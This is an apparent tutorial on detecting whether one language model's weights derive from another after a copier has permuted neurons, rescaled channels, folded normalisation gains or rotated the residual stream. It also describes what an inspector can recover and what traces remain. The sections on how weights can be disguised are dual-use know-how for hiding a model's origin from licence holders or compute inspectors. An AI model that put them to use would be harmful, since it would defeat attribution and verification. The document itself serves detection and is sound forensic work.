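# Comparing neural network weights after reordering, rescaling and rotation: how to tell whether one model derives from another

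## The two sets of weights and the question to settle

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, arranged in hundreds of matrices. Together with a short description of the architecture, the weights determine everything the model computes. Anyone who has the file can copy it, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. Weight comparison is used to decide whether one such file came from another. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, class these methods as intrinsic fingerprinting, which computes identifying numbers from the model as it stands, whereas a watermark must be added before anyone else obtains the model.

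An examiner with a known base model and a suspect model can subtract one set of weights from the other. This often works on an ordinary copy, because light further training changes most weights only slightly. It fails if someone has disguised the copy by reordering the network's internal units, rescaling some of them and rotating others. These changes can leave every output the same, but weights in the same position in the two files no longer correspond. The examiner therefore has to account for them before a comparison means much.

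### Derived and independent models

A derived model is one whose training started from some or all of another model's weights. The usual case is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on new text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also covers a model that someone spliced and pruned from parts of another, and two models that different people fine-tuned from a common ancestor. Two models with a common ancestor have similar weights even though neither came from the other. Similar weights therefore suggest shared descent, but showing which model came from the other, if either did, takes further evidence.

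Two models count as independent if their starting weights, the random numbers that fill their matrices before training, were drawn independently. Zhu and colleagues treat these weights as the only random part of the process. They put everything else, including the data, the order of the batches and even the random choices made during training, into a fixed procedure A, so a finished model is A applied to its starting weights.

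That holds even if both developers trained on exactly the same text. It also holds in distillation, where a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student's weights do depend on the teacher through those outputs, but the outputs are the same however the teacher's internal units are numbered, so they don't transfer the numbering to the student. A fine-tuned model starts with the full numbering of the model it was trained from.

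Behaviour is a poor guide to the distinction. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, put 250 fixed knowledge prompts to a range of models, collected the vocabulary items that each model's late hidden states favoured most, and measured the overlap between models: shared items divided by all items in either list. Independently trained models with identical data overlapped by 0.48, fine-tunes of a shared base by only 0.39. Correcting for differences in vocabulary nearly closes the gap, to 0.35 against 0.33, which still leaves common data counting for about as much as common weights. The method is not useless for lineage, though. It put the documented base among its top two candidates for all five "R1 distillations", models that started from an existing open base and then trained on text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. (These five make a good exercise in the definitions. Each is derived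 from its base and independent of R1.)

This notion of descent does not cover training on another model's outputs, so comparing weights is the wrong way to investigate a developer's complaint about that.

### Who needs the answer

Xu and colleagues describe two situations in which a model's owner needs a test of descent. In the first, a private model leaks through a careless employee or a break-in, and someone redistributes or sells it. In the second, a developer releases a model under a licence that requires attribution or forbids commercial use, and someone makes minimal changes and republishes it in breach of the terms. Some of these cases have become public disputes. Zhu and colleagues point out that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and a test of descent would also let auditors and other outsiders trace which models were built on which.

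Inspectors are the newest group. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models trained with more than roughly 10²⁵ operations in total, but trainers report this figure themselves, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers a harder case, an agreement requiring the United States and China each to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, ask how to turn such goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. One very concrete claim of this kind is that a model started from random weights.

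Whether one model derives from another also affects the count of training operations. Suppose a developer declares a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations from random weights, which is below the European threshold, but the run started from a model that had already used 8 × 10²⁴. The true total is 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and the declaration is false. An inspector who holds the final weights and the earlier model's weights could discover this by comparing them.

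Other researchers check declarations by examining the training process. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the older proof-of-learning scheme, in which the trainer saves snapshots of the weights. A verifier checks that the initialisation appears random and then examines pairs of neighbouring snapshots. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most of the stored snapshots with a signed, append-only record. Each entry includes a compact digest of the weights before and after one training step. The verifier has the full initial state, and replaying randomly chosen steps tests whether they followed the declared procedure. Keeping the record increased training time by at most 19% on a run with about two billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer publish a cryptographic commitment to the initial weights, the data and the architecture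 before the run begins. They call pre-training the root of trust for every later fine-tune. Their proposal is still a design, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

All of these schemes need the trainer's cooperation from the start of training. Weight comparison needs only the finished weights, so it also works on models whose training nobody recorded, but it can only find ancestors whose weights the inspector already has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI chips that would sign certificates of a model's history, and lists identifying possibly obfuscated weights among the difficulties of running such a system. Reordering neurons is one of the easiest ways to obfuscate weights.

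### The parts of a decoder transformer

Most large language models are decoder transformers, networks that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Vectors here are rows, so a layer that applies a matrix W to an input x computes xW. Many papers, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, use column vectors, so their matrices appear transposed.

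The embedding matrix holds one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. At each position in the text, the current token's row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, a vector of width d that runs through the whole network. Every layer has an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) step, and each step takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in.

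Before each step, a normalisation rescales the vector x to a standard size. RMSNorm, the common kind, divides x by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each of the d channels by a learned factor called the normalisation gain. LayerNorm, an older kind, subtracts the mean first.

Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. It consists of several parallel heads, each with four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. A head computes a query xᵢW_Q for position i, and a key xⱼW_K and a value xⱼW_V for every position j up to i. The dot product of the query and each key, divided by the square root of their width, gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head averages the values using these shares, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream. Many models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which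 rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position.

The MLP works on each position separately. In its usual gated form, it computes (σ(xG) ⊙ xU)D, where σ applies the same simple function to each entry of a vector and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron is one of the m hidden units between input and output. Its weights are one column of G, the matching column of U and the matching row of D.

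The model applies a final normalisation to the last layer's output, then multiplies the result by the output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

| Part | Stored weights | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one matrix | vocabulary × d |
| Normalisation | gain | d |
| Attention head | W_Q and W_K | d × d_k each |
| Attention head | W_V | d × d_v |
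| Attention head | W_O | d_v × d |
| Gated MLP | G and U | d × m each |
| Gated MLP | D | m × d |
| Output | one matrix | d × vocabulary |

Every matrix in the table has d as one of its dimensions, so a disguise that rotates the residual stream has to change all of them. A disguise inside one MLP changes only that MLP's matrices.

### Two neurons, swapped

The smallest useful example has two inputs, two neurons and one output. The activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neuron one has incoming weights (1, 3) and outgoing weight 4. Neuron two has incoming weights (2, −2) and outgoing weight 1. The network computes

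4 · ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) + 1 · ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂).

For the input (3, 1) neuron one contributes 4 · 6 = 24, neuron two contributes 4, and the output is 28.

Swapping the two neurons, with each one's incoming and outgoing weights moved together, only changes the order of the terms in the sum. The output is still 28, and it would be unchanged for any other input too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a general formula in which the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so the same holds for any number of neurons. Zhu and colleagues check this for the gated MLP, where each neuron's two columns and one row have to move together.

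The weights in the stored file, however, have changed from 1, 3, 2, −2, 4, 1 to 2, −2, 1, 3, 1, 4. The usual entry-by-entry score is cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for long lists of unrelated random numbers. Here the dot product is 2 − 6 + 2 − 6 + 4 + 4 = 0, so the score is 0 even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

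With two neurons, an examiner could try both orders. But twenty neurons can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a language model's MLP has thousands of neurons in every layer.

Reordering is one example of a symmetry, a change of the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many others. Rescaling is also a symmetry. In the small network, we can multiply neuron one's incoming weights by 10, to (10, 30), and divide its outgoing weight by 10, to 0.4. ReLU of ten times a number is ten times ReLU of that number, so the factors cancel.

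### Permutation matrices, orthogonal matrices and singular values

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by P on the right reorders its columns, and multiplying on the left reorders its rows. If A holds the incoming weights, one column per neuron, and B holds the outgoing weights, one row per neuron, then reordering the neurons replaces A with AP and B with PᵀB. For an input x, the output stays the same because ReLU(xAP)PᵀB = ReLU(xA)PPᵀB = ReLU(xA)B. The first equality holds because ReLU applies the same function to each entry, and the second holds because a permutation followed by its transpose restores the original order.

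An orthogonal matrix Q is a square matrix whose transpose is its inverse, so QQᵀ = I. It rotates or reflects vectors while preserving all lengths and angles. Permutation matrices are a special case. A permutation gives the same result whether it is applied before or after ReLU, but a general rotation does not, because it mixes the coordinates. Different parts of the network therefore allow different changes to the weights that leave the output the same.

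Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors. Multiplying all the vectors of length 1 by a two-by-two matrix turns them into an ellipse, and the singular values are half the lengths of its two axes. Larger matrices produce an ellipsoid with more axes, and the full list of singular values is called the singular-value spectrum. Any matrix W can be written as LΣRᵀ, where L and R are orthogonal and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. Rotating W on both sides gives Q₁WQ₂ = (Q₁L)Σ(RᵀQ₂). The outer factors are still orthogonal and Σ is the same, so the spectrum is unchanged.

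In the two-neuron network, the incoming matrix, with columns (1, 3) and (2, −2), has singular values of about 3.62 and 2.21. The swap doesn't change them, although it reduces the cosine similarity to zero. The rescaling by 10 changes them to about 31.65 and 2.53.

### Three ways to cope with symmetries

The singular values of the swapped network are an example of an invariant, a quantity that is computed from the weights and does not change under a given symmetry. The formal definition in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) requires the value to be the same for every set of weights and every transformation in a stated group. Singular values, for example, are invariant under reordering but not under rescaling. For rescaling, Zhao and colleagues point to products of incoming and outgoing weights. In neuron one, these products are 4 and 12 both before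 the change (1 · 4 and 3 · 4) and after it (10 · 0.4 and 30 · 0.4). Invariants are easy to compute, and the examiner does not have to work out which transformation was applied. However, they lose information. All orthogonal matrices of one size have the same singular values (every one is 1), so equal invariants do not prove equal weights.

Alignment instead tries to undo the disguise by finding the reordering or rotation that brings one model's weights closest to the other's. Much of the technique comes from model merging. Two networks typically have to be aligned before their weights are interpolated, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes, because otherwise the blend mixes neurons that do different jobs. Alignment gives an examiner a map from each neuron of the suspect model to a neuron of the base model, which is much richer evidence than a single score. But searching for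 the best match raises the similarity score and will find some resemblance between any two models, so the score after alignment needs a baseline from models known to be independent.

A canonical form is one standard representative chosen from all the weight settings that symmetries make equivalent. In the small network, one could sort the neurons by outgoing weight, largest first. Both versions then begin with the neuron whose outgoing weight is 4, and entry-by-entry comparison works again. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1990 construction by Hecht-Nielsen, a cone in the space of weights that contains a reordered copy of every network. A canonical form lets an examiner process each model once, on its own, and then compare it with thousands of others. Sorting is fragile, however. If two neurons have outgoing weights 4.00 and 3.99, a little fine-tuning can reverse their order, and the comparison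 then pairs each with the wrong neuron.

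## Folding normalisation gains and recognising a rotated residual stream

An arbitrary rotation of the residual stream leaves the output unchanged only if there are no learned gains between the stream and the matrices that read it, so a copier has to fold the gains into those matrices first.

### Folding the gains into the next matrices

RMSNorm multiplies channel i of x / rms(x) by its gain γᵢ, where rms(x) is the root mean square of x, and the next matrix W multiplies the result by row i of W. Scaling the channel and scaling the row give the same product, so

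((x / rms(x)) ⊙ γ)W = (x / rms(x))ΓW,

where Γ is the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal. Folding replaces W with ΓW and sets all the gains to one. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of the transformations that engineers apply to models before compressing them, points out that every matrix reading the same normalised vector needs the factor. In a gated transformer the attention gain goes into W_Q, W_K and W_V, the MLP gain goes into G and U, and the final gain goes into the output matrix.

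Folding is one case of a wider rescaling symmetry. Doubling a gain and halving the matching rows of W leaves the output unchanged. The output depends on the gains and rows only through their product ΓW, so they mean little separately. An examiner should fold both models before comparing them, because a fingerprint computed from unfolded matrices can change even when the function hasn't.

### Rotating the stream

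Let R be an orthogonal d × d matrix. The root mean square of x is its length divided by √d, and R preserves length, so rms(xR) = rms(x). Once all the gains are one, normalising xR therefore gives the same result as normalising x and then multiplying by R. Software usually adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, prove that the argument still holds with this constant.

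Write W_in for any matrix that reads the stream and W_out for any matrix that writes to it. The rest follows from tracking one token through the network:

1. The embedding ER puts xR on the stream where the base model has x.
2. Normalisation turns xR into nR, where n is the base model's normalised vector.
3. The reading matrix RᵀW_in computes nRRᵀW_in = nW_in. Everything inside the layer, including attention scores and neuron activations, is the same as in the base model.
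4. The writing matrix W_outR produces yR where the base model has y.
5. The addition gives xR + yR = (x + y)R, so the stream is still the base model's stream times R, and steps 2 to 5 repeat in the next layer.
6. The output matrix RᵀW_head cancels the last R, and the token scores come out unchanged.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this and called the property computational invariance. Because of step 5, the whole model must use the same R. If two layers wrote with different rotations, their sum would be meaningless to the next layer. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, considered which linear changes a copier could make where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and also found that every layer must use the same orthogonal matrix.

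| Weights | After folding and rotation |
|---|---|
| Embedding E | ER |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V, G, U | RᵀΓW, with the gains of the norm just before |
| W_O, D | W_OR, DR |
| Output matrix W_head | RᵀΓW_head, with the final gains |
| Gains | 1 |

A two-channel example shows why the gains have to be folded before the stream is rotated. The vector x = (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so it normalises to (0.2, 1.4). Gains of (3, 1) turn this into (0.6, 1.4), and a next matrix with the single column (1, 2) gives an output of 0.6 + 2.8 = 3.4. Folding the gains into the matrix changes the column to (3, 2). Rotating by the matrix R with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) then changes x to xR = (−5, 5), which still has a root mean square of 5 and normalises to (−1, 1). The column becomes Rᵀ(3, 2) = (0.2, 3.6), and the output is still −0.2 + 3.6 = 3.4. Without folding, the gains stay at (3, 1), the column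 (1, 2) rotates to (−1, 2), and the output changes to 3 + 2 = 5.

A d × d orthogonal matrix R has d² entries, but the condition RRᵀ = I imposes d(d + 1)/2 equations on them, one for the length of each row and one for the right angle between each pair of rows. That leaves d(d − 1)/2 free numbers, or 8,386,560 for d = 4096, a common width. A transformation inside one attention head of width 128 has at most 128² = 16,384. R has too many free numbers to find by trying candidates, so an examiner has to solve for it.

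### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the part of x along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that LayerNorm does not allow arbitrary rotations. For example, the vector (5, 5) has mean 5, so subtracting the mean gives (0, 0). Rotating (5, 5) clockwise by 45 degrees first gives about (7.07, 0), and subtracting the mean then gives about (3.54, −3.54).

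With LayerNorm and folded gains, R must therefore map the all-ones direction to itself or to its opposite. This still leaves R with (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free parameters, or 8,382,465 for d = 4096, only 4,095 fewer than with RMSNorm.

A copier can also remove the restriction. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix M = I − J/d, where J is a d × d matrix of ones. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues multiply M into every matrix that writes to the stream, so E becomes EM and W_out becomes W_outM. The stream then always has mean zero, so the subtraction has no effect. The gains fold forward as before, and LayerNorm's learned offset β becomes a bias βW_in in the next layer. The result is an RMSNorm network that has the same outputs and allows any rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) use the same rewriting in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*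 to align independently trained GPT-2 models.

After a model is converted from LayerNorm to RMSNorm, the matrices that write to its residual stream have no output along the all-ones direction. Rotating the stream changes this direction, but it remains the same for every writing matrix. An examiner can therefore check whether each of these matrices has one singular value close to zero, and whether the corresponding direction in the stream is the same throughout the model. There is no reason to expect this pattern in a model trained with RMSNorm from the start.

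### Tied embeddings, biases and extra norms

Some models use a single matrix for both embedding and output, so that W_head = Eᵀ. Rotation alone preserves this tie, because RᵀEᵀ is the transpose of ER. Folding the final gains breaks it, because the output matrix becomes ΓEᵀ while the embedding stays E, and the file must then store both matrices. After folding and rotation, the output matrix equals S times the transpose of the rotated embedding, where S = RᵀΓR is a symmetric d × d matrix whose singular values are the absolute values of the base model's final gains. An examiner can solve for S by least squares from the suspect's file alone. If the two matrices were never tied, no such S will fit well.

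Rotation changes a bias that a layer adds to the stream from b to bR, but leaves a bias inside a layer, such as one on the queries, unchanged. In mixture-of-experts models, a small router matrix selects which MLPs, called experts, process each token. Jokar notes that the rotation folds into the router and the experts as it does into an ordinary layer.

The position of the norms makes a bigger difference. The transformers described so far use the pre-norm design, in which each layer normalises its own copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself unnormalised. A post-norm transformer normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the gains affect both the next layer and everything after it. Folding can move the gains into the next layer's matrices, but the path that skips that layer has no matrix to absorb them. If the gains stay where they are, RᵀΓR must again be diagonal, so R can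 only combine reorderings, sign changes and rotations among channels with equal gains.

A norm on a layer's output, as in Google's Gemma 2, causes the same problem. Its gains act just before the addition, with no matrix in between. A copier who wants an arbitrary rotation in such a model must add a matrix to the forward pass or make the gains equal, and making them equal changes the function. The damage may be slight. Yukhimchuk and colleagues replaced the norms in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, both pre-norm models, with RMSNorm using one learned gain for all channels, and report that perplexity rose by only 0.4% after fine-tuning. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

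### Why engineers rotate models

Engineers use this symmetry mainly to make models smaller, so a suspect model may have been rotated for an innocent reason. SliceGPT ran sample text through a model, found the directions in which the stream varied most, rotated the stream to make these the leading channels, and deleted the rest. Because the best directions differed from layer to layer, Ashkboos and colleagues gave each attention or MLP block its own rotation and added a matrix to each skip connection to convert between them. These added matrices make a sliced model easy to recognise. Cutting 25% left Meta's Llama-2 70B with 96% of its accuracy on standard tasks, or 99% after a little fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, its perplexity rose from 3.32 to 4.60.

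Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, became the more common use. Numbers in a group share one scale, set by the largest. A 4-bit grid with seven steps on each side of zero needs a step of 10 to reach a value of 70, and a neighbouring value of 3 then rounds to zero. Transformers have a few outlier channels with values far larger than the rest, which make 4-bit activations very inaccurate. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) folds the gains and rotates the stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d, with some signs chosen at random. Such a matrix spreads a spike like (8, 0, 0, 0) into four entries of size 4. Rotating a 70-billion-parameter model took five minutes on one GPU. With weights, activations and the attention cache all at 4 bits, Llama-2 70B's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.79, and at 8 bits the increase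 almost disappeared.

Other orthogonal matrices also work, but less well. Quantised Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 6.10 with the Hadamard rotation and 7.45 with a uniformly random one, compared with 5.47 at 16 bits. *DFRot* (2024) traced the gap between the two rotations to rare tokens with extremely large activations, since the gap disappeared when those tokens stayed at 16 bits.

By 2026 most competitive 4-bit research methods began with such a transformation, according to Jokar, whose survey classifies 43 of them. SpinQuant learns the rotation instead of fixing it and gets Llama-2 7B to a perplexity of 5.96. FlatQuant gets to 5.78 with learned maps that need not be orthogonal. Some of these maps cannot be folded into the model's weights, so they have to run alongside it. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weights easier to approximate with compact structured matrices.

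Developers release rotated models less often than this research might suggest. Jokar found no transformation in the 4-bit weights of several large mixture-of-experts releases, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Meta published one 4-bit model in two versions, one with SpinQuant rotations and one that relied on further training instead. Other systems rotate only while the model runs and don't rotate the stored residual stream. The inference program llama.cpp rotates the attention cache, and *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) applies a Hadamard matrix of width 16 just before matrix multiplications during training.

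Privacy is a newer reason to rotate a model. In Yukhimchuk and colleagues' scheme, a client rotates an open model with a secret rotation R and uploads its layers to an untrusted server, which then processes the client's text without seeing the unrotated hidden states. The server can try to recover R by comparing the uploaded weights with the public ones, as an examiner would.

A rotation is unremarkable in a low-bit file from a quantisation tool, but it needs more explaining in a 16-bit model that a developer presents as trained from scratch. A model rotated for an innocent reason can still derive from another model, as Meta's rotated release derives from the unrotated one.

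### Signs that someone folded or rotated a model

The easiest sign of folding to check for is gains that all equal one. Learned gains normally differ between channels, so finding only ones suggests folding, unless the architecture never had learned gains. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a variant that folds the gains and leaves a constant other than one in their place. Varied gains are only weak evidence against folding, because after rotating, a copier can write in any nonzero gains and divide the matching rows by them.

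Missing outlier channels are better evidence of rotation. Jokar measures outliers by dividing the largest entry by the root mean square. For a vector of width 4096 with only one nonzero channel, this ratio is 64, and after a random rotation its expected value is at most about 4.2. On a real activation matrix, a rotation reduced the ratio from 28 to 5. An examiner can run some text through the suspect model and check whether a few channels dominate, as they do in related models of the same design. Reordering channels or flipping their signs doesn't remove outliers, so unusually even channels suggest that the channels were mixed together. A different training recipe could also produce even channels, so they justify testing for rotation but don't prove it.

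The distribution of the weights gives a weaker hint of rotation. Each rotated weight is a sum of d original weights with coefficients of mixed sign, and sums of many terms tend towards a Gaussian distribution. But developers commonly draw the initial weights from a Gaussian anyway, and a single Hadamard rotation doesn't guarantee a Gaussian distribution for every set of weights.

If the examiner has a base model and can recover R, the entries of R may show how the rotation was produced. For d = 4096, a Hadamard rotation has entries of exactly 1/64 and −1/64. This pattern points to a quantisation tool, though a copier could use the same tool. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to explain any large rotation. Zhang and Goldstein argue that the loss is the same at every rotation of a model, so its gradient has no component in those directions and training does not push the weights along them. The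 argument is exact only for optimisers that treat all directions alike. Adam, the usual choice, scales each coordinate separately, but they report that related models stay closely aligned even after trillions of further training tokens.

Rotation also leaves a trace through rounding, because it computes new numbers and must round each to fit the file, whereas reordering only moves the existing ones. Rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4% in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and by up to about 0.05% in float16. The outputs of a rotated copy therefore match the base model's only approximately, and the QuaRot paper states that outputs are unchanged only "assuming sufficient precision". If an examiner undoes the rotation and the remaining difference is a few tenths of a per cent of a bfloat16 matrix's overall size, rounding alone can account for it. A much larger difference means that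 someone also trained the copy further, quantised it more coarsely or changed it in some other way.

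## Listing the reorderings and rescalings inside attention and MLP layers

A rotation of the residual stream has to be the same in every layer, but a copier can change the weights inside an attention or MLP step differently in each layer. The step's last matrix only has to undo the change before the result returns to the stream. If neither a nonlinear function nor RoPE lies between one matrix and the next, the copier can multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. An activation function or RoPE between them rules out most of these matrices.

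### MLPs with a single branch

Older transformers such as GPT-2 use an MLP without a gate, σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. A copier can reorder its m neurons as in the two-neuron example, as long as the entries of b₁ move too. Theus and colleagues class GELU, the activation in GPT-2, among the functions that allow only reordering. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It nearly equals ReLU for large z but curves around zero, so rescaling a neuron changes the result. For example, GELU(1) is about 0.84, but doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one gives GELU(2)/2, which is about 0.98.

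With ReLU, a copier can also rescale each neuron as in that example, by any positive factor c, if they also multiply the bias by c. That gives the layer m free parameters, one per neuron. The factor has to be positive because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). Squared ReLU, which some of Nvidia's models use, allows the same rescaling, but the outgoing weights must be divided by c².

Neurons can be rescaled for quantisation rather than to disguise a copied model. In *FPTQuant*, van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) trace the use of ReLU rescaling in quantisation to a 2019 method for image networks. Rescaling can leave less evidence than rotation. If the scaling factor c is a power of two, rescaling changes only the exponent of each stored number, so nothing needs rounding unless a number overflows or underflows.

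Theus and colleagues add that someone copying a model can split one ReLU neuron into two that contribute, say, 30% and 70% of its output. This requires a spare neuron, so it matters mainly for widened models.

### Gated MLPs

Most current language models use the gated form, (σ(xG) ⊙ xU)D, usually with the activation SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU. Each neuron's gate value multiplies its up value, so a single permutation P must reorder all three matrices, giving GP, UP and PᵀD. An examiner can therefore estimate the permutation separately from each matrix, and Zhang and Goldstein expect the three estimates to agree.

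The gate branch can't be rescaled, for the same reason as in a GELU layer. But the up branch has no activation, so a copier can multiply column i of U by any non-zero number and divide row i of D by the same number. Suppose a neuron has a gate value of 0.9, an up value of 3 and a single outgoing weight of 5. It contributes 0.9 · 3 · 5 = 13.5. Multiplying the up column by −2 and dividing the outgoing weight by −2 gives 0.9 · (−6) · (−2.5), which is also 13.5. So the layer has m free parameters, as with ReLU, but here they can be negative too. FPTQuant merges a scale for each channel into the up and down matrices in this way. If the gate used ReLU instead of SiLU, its columns could also be rescaled by positive factors.

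Meta's Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP. The number of ways to order them is 14,336!, or about 10⁵³³⁶³. Its 32 layers can all have different orders, which brings the exponent to about 1.7 million. (The size of this number says little about how hard the order is to recover, because an examiner can compare neurons pair by pair instead of trying whole orderings.)

*GaugeQuant* (2026), which describes a quantisation method built on these symmetries, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the neurons. Inserting a rotation R before the down matrix and Rᵀ into it leaves the output unchanged, but R would have to pass back through the activation and the entry-by-entry product to reach the gate and up matrices. Some quantised models do contain a rotated down matrix, because their software applies the matching rotation while the model runs. FPTQuant, for example, uses a Hadamard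 matrix for this rotation. If the gate and up matrices match the base model's but the down matrix seems unrelated, an examiner should therefore read the model's code to check for such a rotation.

### Values and outputs

Attention gives a copier much more room. Write sᵢⱼ for the share of attention that position i gives to position j. One head adds

(Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xⱼW_V)W_O

to the stream at position i. The shares are ordinary numbers that multiply whole value vectors, so there is nothing nonlinear between W_V and W_O. For any invertible d_v × d_v matrix B, replacing W_V with W_VB and W_O with B⁻¹W_O leaves the output unchanged, because BB⁻¹ = I. Only the product W_VW_O matters.

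B has d_v² free parameters, or 16,384 for a head of width 128. FPTQuant allows B to be any invertible matrix. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes the special case in which B is a rotation, and GaugeQuant uses the same case. A rotation has 128 · 127 / 2 = 8,128 free parameters, about half as many, so an examiner who looks only for rotations can miss a disguised head. Zhang and Goldstein concede that their method may not recover a general B.

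In practice, rounding limits which B a copier can use. If B stretches some directions a thousand times more than others, multiplying by B⁻¹ can magnify the rounding errors in the stored W_VB by a similar factor. A copier who wants the model to keep working will choose a B that stretches all directions more evenly.

### Queries and keys without RoPE

The attention score between positions i and j, before division by √d_k, is the dot product of a query and a key, xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ. For any invertible d_k × d_k matrix A, someone copying the model can replace W_Q with W_QA and W_K with W_KA⁻ᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The score doesn't change, because the new product W_QAA⁻¹W_Kᵀ equals W_QW_Kᵀ. The choice of A gives d_k² free parameters per head.

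This applies to GPT-2 and other models that mark positions by adding a vector to each token's embedding. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that sinusoidal position vectors, the kind in the original transformer, do not change the symmetries. Models add these vectors before attention, so W_Q and W_K still multiply each other directly.

Even without RoPE, these transformations preserve most of the information in the weights. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the attention parameters that have no separate effect on the output. With H heads of the usual width d/H, they make up 1/(2H) of the total, or about 4% for 12 heads.

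Training can move the weights a little along these directions. Gradient descent with very small steps would keep the matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K constant, because the loss depends only on W_QW_Kᵀ. Morrow trained a small character-level model on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps and found that the size of this matrix stayed constant under plain stochastic gradient descent but clearly changed under AdamW, a variant of Adam. A is therefore unlikely to be exactly the identity between a base model and its fine-tune, though we can't tell from such a small run how far a large model would drift.

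### What RoPE leaves

Each of the d_k/2 coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates forms a plane, and each plane turns at its own speed. Let Rᵢ be the matrix that does this at position i. The query becomes xᵢW_QRᵢ and the key becomes xⱼW_KRⱼ. Since RᵢRⱼᵀ = Rᵢ₋ⱼ, the score is now

xᵢW_Q Rᵢ₋ⱼ W_Kᵀxⱼᵀ,

with a rotation between the two weight matrices that depends on the distance between the tokens. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive what a copier can still do. In row-vector form the argument goes as follows:

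1. Suppose the copier replaces W_Q with W_QA and W_K with W_KC. If W_Q and W_K have full rank, every score stays the same exactly when ARₜCᵀ = Rₜ for every distance t.
2. At t = 0 there is no rotation, so ACᵀ = I and C = A⁻ᵀ, as before.
3. Putting this back into the equation gives ARₜ = RₜA. The matrix A must commute with every RoPE rotation.
4. Divide A into 2 × 2 blocks. A block off the diagonal would feed one plane into another that rotates at a different speed, and the result would depend on whether the rotation came before or after. These blocks must be zero.
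5. Each block on the diagonal must commute with rotations of its own plane. The only invertible matrices that do are a rotation by some angle α times a positive scale s.
6. The matching block of A⁻ᵀ is then a rotation by the same α times 1/s.

So in each RoPE plane, the copier can rotate the queries and keys by the same angle, and can multiply the queries by a factor and divide the keys by the same factor. A head of width 128 has 64 planes with two free parameters each, which gives 128 parameters, compared with 16,384 without RoPE. Tran et al. and Morrow arrive at the same group. A scale and an angle specify a non-zero complex number, so Tran et al. write the group as d_k/2 copies of the non-zero complex numbers, one for each plane.

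An example shows why both coordinates of a plane need the same scale. A query (1, 1) and a key (1, 1) have a score of 2 at distance zero. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the score is still 2. If the tokens are far enough apart that RoPE turns the query by 90 degrees relative to the key, the original query becomes (−1, 1) and its score is 0, while the altered query becomes (−1, 2) and its score is 1.5.

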